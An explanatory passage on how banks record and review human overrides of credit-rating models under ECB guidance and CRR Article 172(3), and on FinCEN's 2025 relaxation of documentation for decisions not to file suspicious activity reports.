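The ECB's current guide to internal models (2026) defines an override as a discretionary change to an input, an intermediate result or the final grade. Answering the model's set questions doesn't count, because the answers are part of the model. Automatic adjustments, such as one for a borrower more than 30 days late, don't count either. The guide allows overrides only to account for information about creditworthiness that the model doesn't capture well. EU law requires banks to complement a statistical model with human judgement,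 but the ECB says they should rely more on the model where they have more data. It expects few overrides for household loans, for which banks hold highly standardised information.

### What Article 172(3) requires

The rule on override records is Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation. It obliges a bank that uses its own ratings to do four things:

- document when human judgement may override the model's inputs or outputs, and who approves this
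- document each override and who was responsible for it
- analyse how the loans with overridden ratings later perform
- include in that analysis the performance of loans that each particular person overrode, covering everyone responsible

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1623* (2024) overhauled the capital rules but changed only the first paragraph of Article 172, so these duties still apply.

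In its guide, the ECB expects a bank's policy to list the acceptable justifications for overrides and set maximum limits, such as how many grades an officer may raise a borrower and what share of ratings officers may override, but it gives no figure for either. Banks should restrict upgrades more tightly than downgrades, partly because banks and officers can both gain from upgrades, which reduce the capital a bank must hold and can help an officer win a deal. The Spanish rule is similar in letting police raise a woman's risk level but not lower it.

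The bank should keep the interim and final ratings and record the reasons for any override, in more detail when the change is large. Each year it should compare the ratings before and after overrides to see which separated good borrowers from bad ones more accurately. It should also sort the overrides by cause and consider adding any recurring cause to the model. The ECB treats a large number of overrides as a possible sign that the model is weak. If overrides don't consistently make ratings more accurate, the bank should tighten its override policy.

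Bank staff must explain their decision only when they depart from the model. But unlike the Home Office, a bank must also test the advice its staff accepted, because it compares the predicted default rate in every grade with the actual rate.

### Eighty overrides and what they teach

Suppose a bank has 1,000 business borrowers, and its model puts 280 of them in grade D, which has a predicted one-year default rate of 10%. The predicted rate is 5% for grade C and 20% for grade E. Officers override 80 ratings, all in grade D, moving 50 borrowers up to C and 30 down to E. A year later the bank counts the defaults.

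| Borrowers the model put in grade D | Number | Defaults expected from the original grade | Defaults expected from the final grade | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded to C | 50 | 5 | 2.5 | 4 (8%) |
| Downgraded to E | 30 | 3 | 6 | 6 (20%) |
| Left in D | 200 | 20 | 20 | 20 (10%) |

The bank can see from the override records that the model put two quite different groups in the same grade, since the downgraded borrowers defaulted two and a half times as often as the upgraded ones. The total number of defaults hides this difference, because the model predicted 28 among the 280 borrowers and 30 occurred. If most of the downgrades cite the loss of a major customer, the bank could consider adding that to the model as an input. It should first check the 200 borrowers whose grades nobody changed, because some of them may also have lost a major customer and kept repaying.

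The officers' downgrades were about right, but their upgrades went too far. The upgraded borrowers defaulted less often than expected for grade D but more often than expected for grade C. Officers can be good at telling which borrowers are safer and still misjudge by how much. A bank proposed this comparison in a question to the European Banking Authority (EBA). It argued that if the actual default rate lies between the rates for the old and new grades, the overrides have distorted the estimates and the bank should correct for this.

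The EBA's answer to that bank also affects other borrowers. When a bank estimates the default rate of a grade, it must generally count the borrowers whom officers moved there. Suppose the model itself put 200 borrowers in grade C and 10 of them defaulted, a rate of 5%. If 4 of the 50 upgraded borrowers also defaulted, the grade has 14 defaults among 250 borrowers, or 5.6%. Over time, the officers' upgrades raise the estimated risk of every company in grade C. This protects the bank from holding too little capital, but partly to the disadvantage of companies the model itself placed in that grade.

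Article 172(3) also requires banks to assess how the overrides made by each person performed. Suppose two officers made 25 upgrades each, and one had a single default (4%) while the other had three (12%). If four defaults fell at random among the 50 borrowers, a split at least as uneven as three to one would happen about 61% of the time, so the bank has learned almost nothing about which officer is better.

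A manager can still use these figures to choose whose files to read. If the second officer's three failed upgrades all rest on a sentence such as "long-standing client, confident in management", the reasons are more revealing than the rate. A reviewer can check a reason such as "insurer paid the fire claim in March" without waiting for a default. The analysis also omits officers who never override a rating. An officer who knew about the bankrupt customer and left the furniture maker in grade D made a worse mistake than many of those on the list.

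### Why the evidence comes slowly

Even the results for the whole group are uncertain after one year. If the upgraded borrowers belonged in grade C, four or more of the 50 would still default about 24% of the time. If they belonged in grade D, four or fewer would default about 43% of the time. Five years with the same pattern would produce 20 defaults among 250 upgrades. That would be strong evidence that the upgrades were too generous, because 20 or more defaults would occur only about 3% of the time if the borrowers belonged in grade C. It would still be weak evidence that the officers had picked out safer borrowers at all.

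The example also uses high default rates. In a grade where the bank expects 2% of borrowers to default each year, it would see about one default a year among 50 upgraded borrowers. A bank that lends to large companies may wait years to see any.

By then the model may have changed. The bank that wrote to the EBA pointed out that overrides of an old model can't simply carry over to a new one, which may already include the information that prompted them. The EBA accepted that old grades may no longer be usable, in which case it expects the bank to adjust its estimates as far as it can and add a safety margin for the uncertainty. These steps address the capital but don't restore the lost evidence about the officers.

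An override can also change the outcome it is later judged by. A downgraded company may have to pay more interest or accept a smaller credit line, which could push it into default and make the downgrade look correct. Closer monitoring could instead prevent the default and make the downgrade look like a mistake. If the bank refuses the loan after a downgrade, it can't observe whether the company would have repaid, which is the same problem the bail researchers faced.

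### Limits that block good overrides

A cap on overrides prevents officers from quietly replacing the model with their own opinions, but it limits sound and unsound overrides alike. Suppose the bank in the example had allowed officers to override only 5% of its 1,000 ratings, or 50 instead of 80. If they had used all 50 on upgrades, which please customers, the cap would have blocked the 30 sound downgrades and none of the unsound upgrades. Those 30 companies would have stayed in grade D, and the bank would have expected three defaults among them and had six.

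Limiting only upgrades would avoid that result and fit the ECB's advice to be stricter with them, but it would still block a well-founded upgrade late in the year if colleagues had used up the allowance. A numerical limit can do less harm if exceeding it triggers a review instead of blocking further overrides. The ECB already expects banks to set thresholds for their yearly analysis of overrides and to investigate when they cross one. An override rate of 8% would then prompt staff to check whether the model had missed something, without forcing anyone to leave a wrong grade in place.

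Officers may also get round a cap on overrides through their answers to the set questions. The European guidelines, as reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017), allow human judgement when staff answer those questions as well as when they override inputs or outputs. An officer who has no overrides left can rate a company's management "good" instead of "average" and get the desired grade without recording an override, much as some Polish clerks adjusted answers to change a job-seeker's profile. The ECB's best safeguard against this is to have different analysts rate the same borrowers independently and compare the results. It expects this test at least where judgement is the main part of the rating.

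### How American banks handle a money-laundering alert

American banks must file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Software typically searches customers' transactions for suspicious patterns and raises alerts. A common pattern is a series of cash deposits just under $10,000, because banks must separately report cash transactions totaling more than that in a day, and splitting up a sum to avoid that report is a crime called structuring.

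An analyst usually first compares the transactions behind the alert with the customer's business, past behaviour and documents. If there is an innocent explanation, the analyst overrides the alert by closing it. Otherwise the analyst escalates it to an investigator, who gathers more evidence, and a compliance officer or committee decides whether to file a report. The bank must file if a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that, for example, the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules. It generally has 30 days to file after first detecting the relevant facts, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect at first.

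Suppose a restaurant deposits between $9,400 and $9,900 in cash every Monday, and the bank's software flags this as possible structuring. An analyst finds that the deposits rise and fall with the restaurant's card sales and have followed the same pattern for six years. The analyst closes the alert and must decide how much to write down.

In 2006 FinCEN encouraged banks to document decisions not to file a suspicious activity report, but did not require it. For years, many banks kept extensive records anyway. They had good reason to, because if a customer later turned out to be a launderer, the file would be the bank's evidence that someone had reviewed the case and had a reason for not reporting it. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reports that the law firm WilmerHale described a "defensive documentation" culture. In September 2025 John Hurley, the Treasury official responsible for financial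 intelligence, acknowledged the industry's complaint about an "increasingly onerous level of documentation", according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*.

### The October 2025 answers

On 9 October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and four federal regulators of banks and credit unions said that financial institutions have "no requirement or expectation" to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law on money laundering, or its regulations. If a bank chooses to keep a record, a short statement will usually be enough, though it may want to write more about a complex investigation.

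Two other answers also reduce paperwork. A bank doesn't have to report cash transactions just because they are close to $10,000, so it would have to report the restaurant's deposits only if there were some further sign of evasion. After filing a report, a bank also doesn't have to review the customer separately to see whether the activity has continued, provided that its ordinary controls are reasonably designed to catch it.

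In its press release, FinCEN (2025) said that banks should not spend resources on work that doesn't give law enforcement the information it needs. Hurley said that reports should provide the most useful information and not overwhelm the system "with noise". That is a reason to file fewer weak reports, but a note about a decision not to file stays at the bank and adds no noise. The better argument for dropping the notes is that a nervous analyst may file a needless report if closing an alert requires a long memo.

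The change also means that closing an alert now takes less explaining than filing a report, since a bank must still describe the suspicious activity when it files but need not write anything when it closes an alert. This should reduce defensive reports, but it also makes it easier to close an alert without examining it. The agencies said they had drawn on feedback from financial institutions but cited no measurement of how often banks close alerts wrongly.

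Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity* calls the answer a reversal of longstanding guidance. This slightly overstates the change, because the 2006 guidance was only encouragement and the agencies say their answers alter no legal requirement. The answers do change what a bank can expect an examiner to ask for. Mondaq's *New FinCEN FAQs Clarify Certain SAR Filing Requirements* still considers it prudent to record decisions not to file.

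### What has happened since

The answer on documentation still stood in late November 2026, and the main proposals deal with other matters. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed rules that would let banks concentrate their anti-money-laundering programmes on higher-risk activity. Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves out reform of suspicious activity reports. In October, *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) still described the overhaul as a proposal and reported a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. The Federal Reserve has since proposed its own amendments, according to *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026).

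Banks may not reveal that they have filed a report, which can make staff afraid to question customers. National Law Review's *New Guidance Addresses SAR Confidentiality and Customer Communications* (2026) explains that, under a joint statement of 2 September 2026, banks may discuss suspicious transactions with customers and ask about their business if they don't disclose a report. The analyst can therefore phone the restaurant and ask about its Monday deposits, which checks the alert better than rereading the transactions that triggered it.

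### Learning from closed alerts

Credit officers' records can improve a model because defaults eventually show which overrides were right. Banks have no equivalent test for analysts' records, since laundering behind a wrongly closed alert may never come to light and banks often don't learn what investigators did with the reports they filed. According to the Mondaq article on the April proposal, the reforms still to come include greater openness from law enforcement about how it uses these reports.

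A bank can make up for part of this by having a second analyst review a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the first analyst's decision. It can also recheck closed alerts on customers it later reports. Both methods work much better if the first analyst recorded a reason. For the restaurant, one line is enough: "Deposits match card sales, same pattern for six years, owner confirmed weekly banking." A reviewer can check each part of that line, and if many alerts are closed for similar reasons, the bank can adjust the rule that raised them. A compulsory drop-down list would probably produce the same uninformative entries as the lists for drug warnings.

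The April proposal could make this sampling more important. It would encourage banks to use AI in monitoring, according to Paul Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* (2026). A system trained on alerts that analysts closed will also learn their mistakes, since nobody has established which closures were right. The proposal also aims to stop examiners from substituting their own judgement for a bank's reasonably designed programme, according to Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance* (2026). Examiners would then have less room to question how a bank handles its alerts, so more would depend on the bank's own checks.
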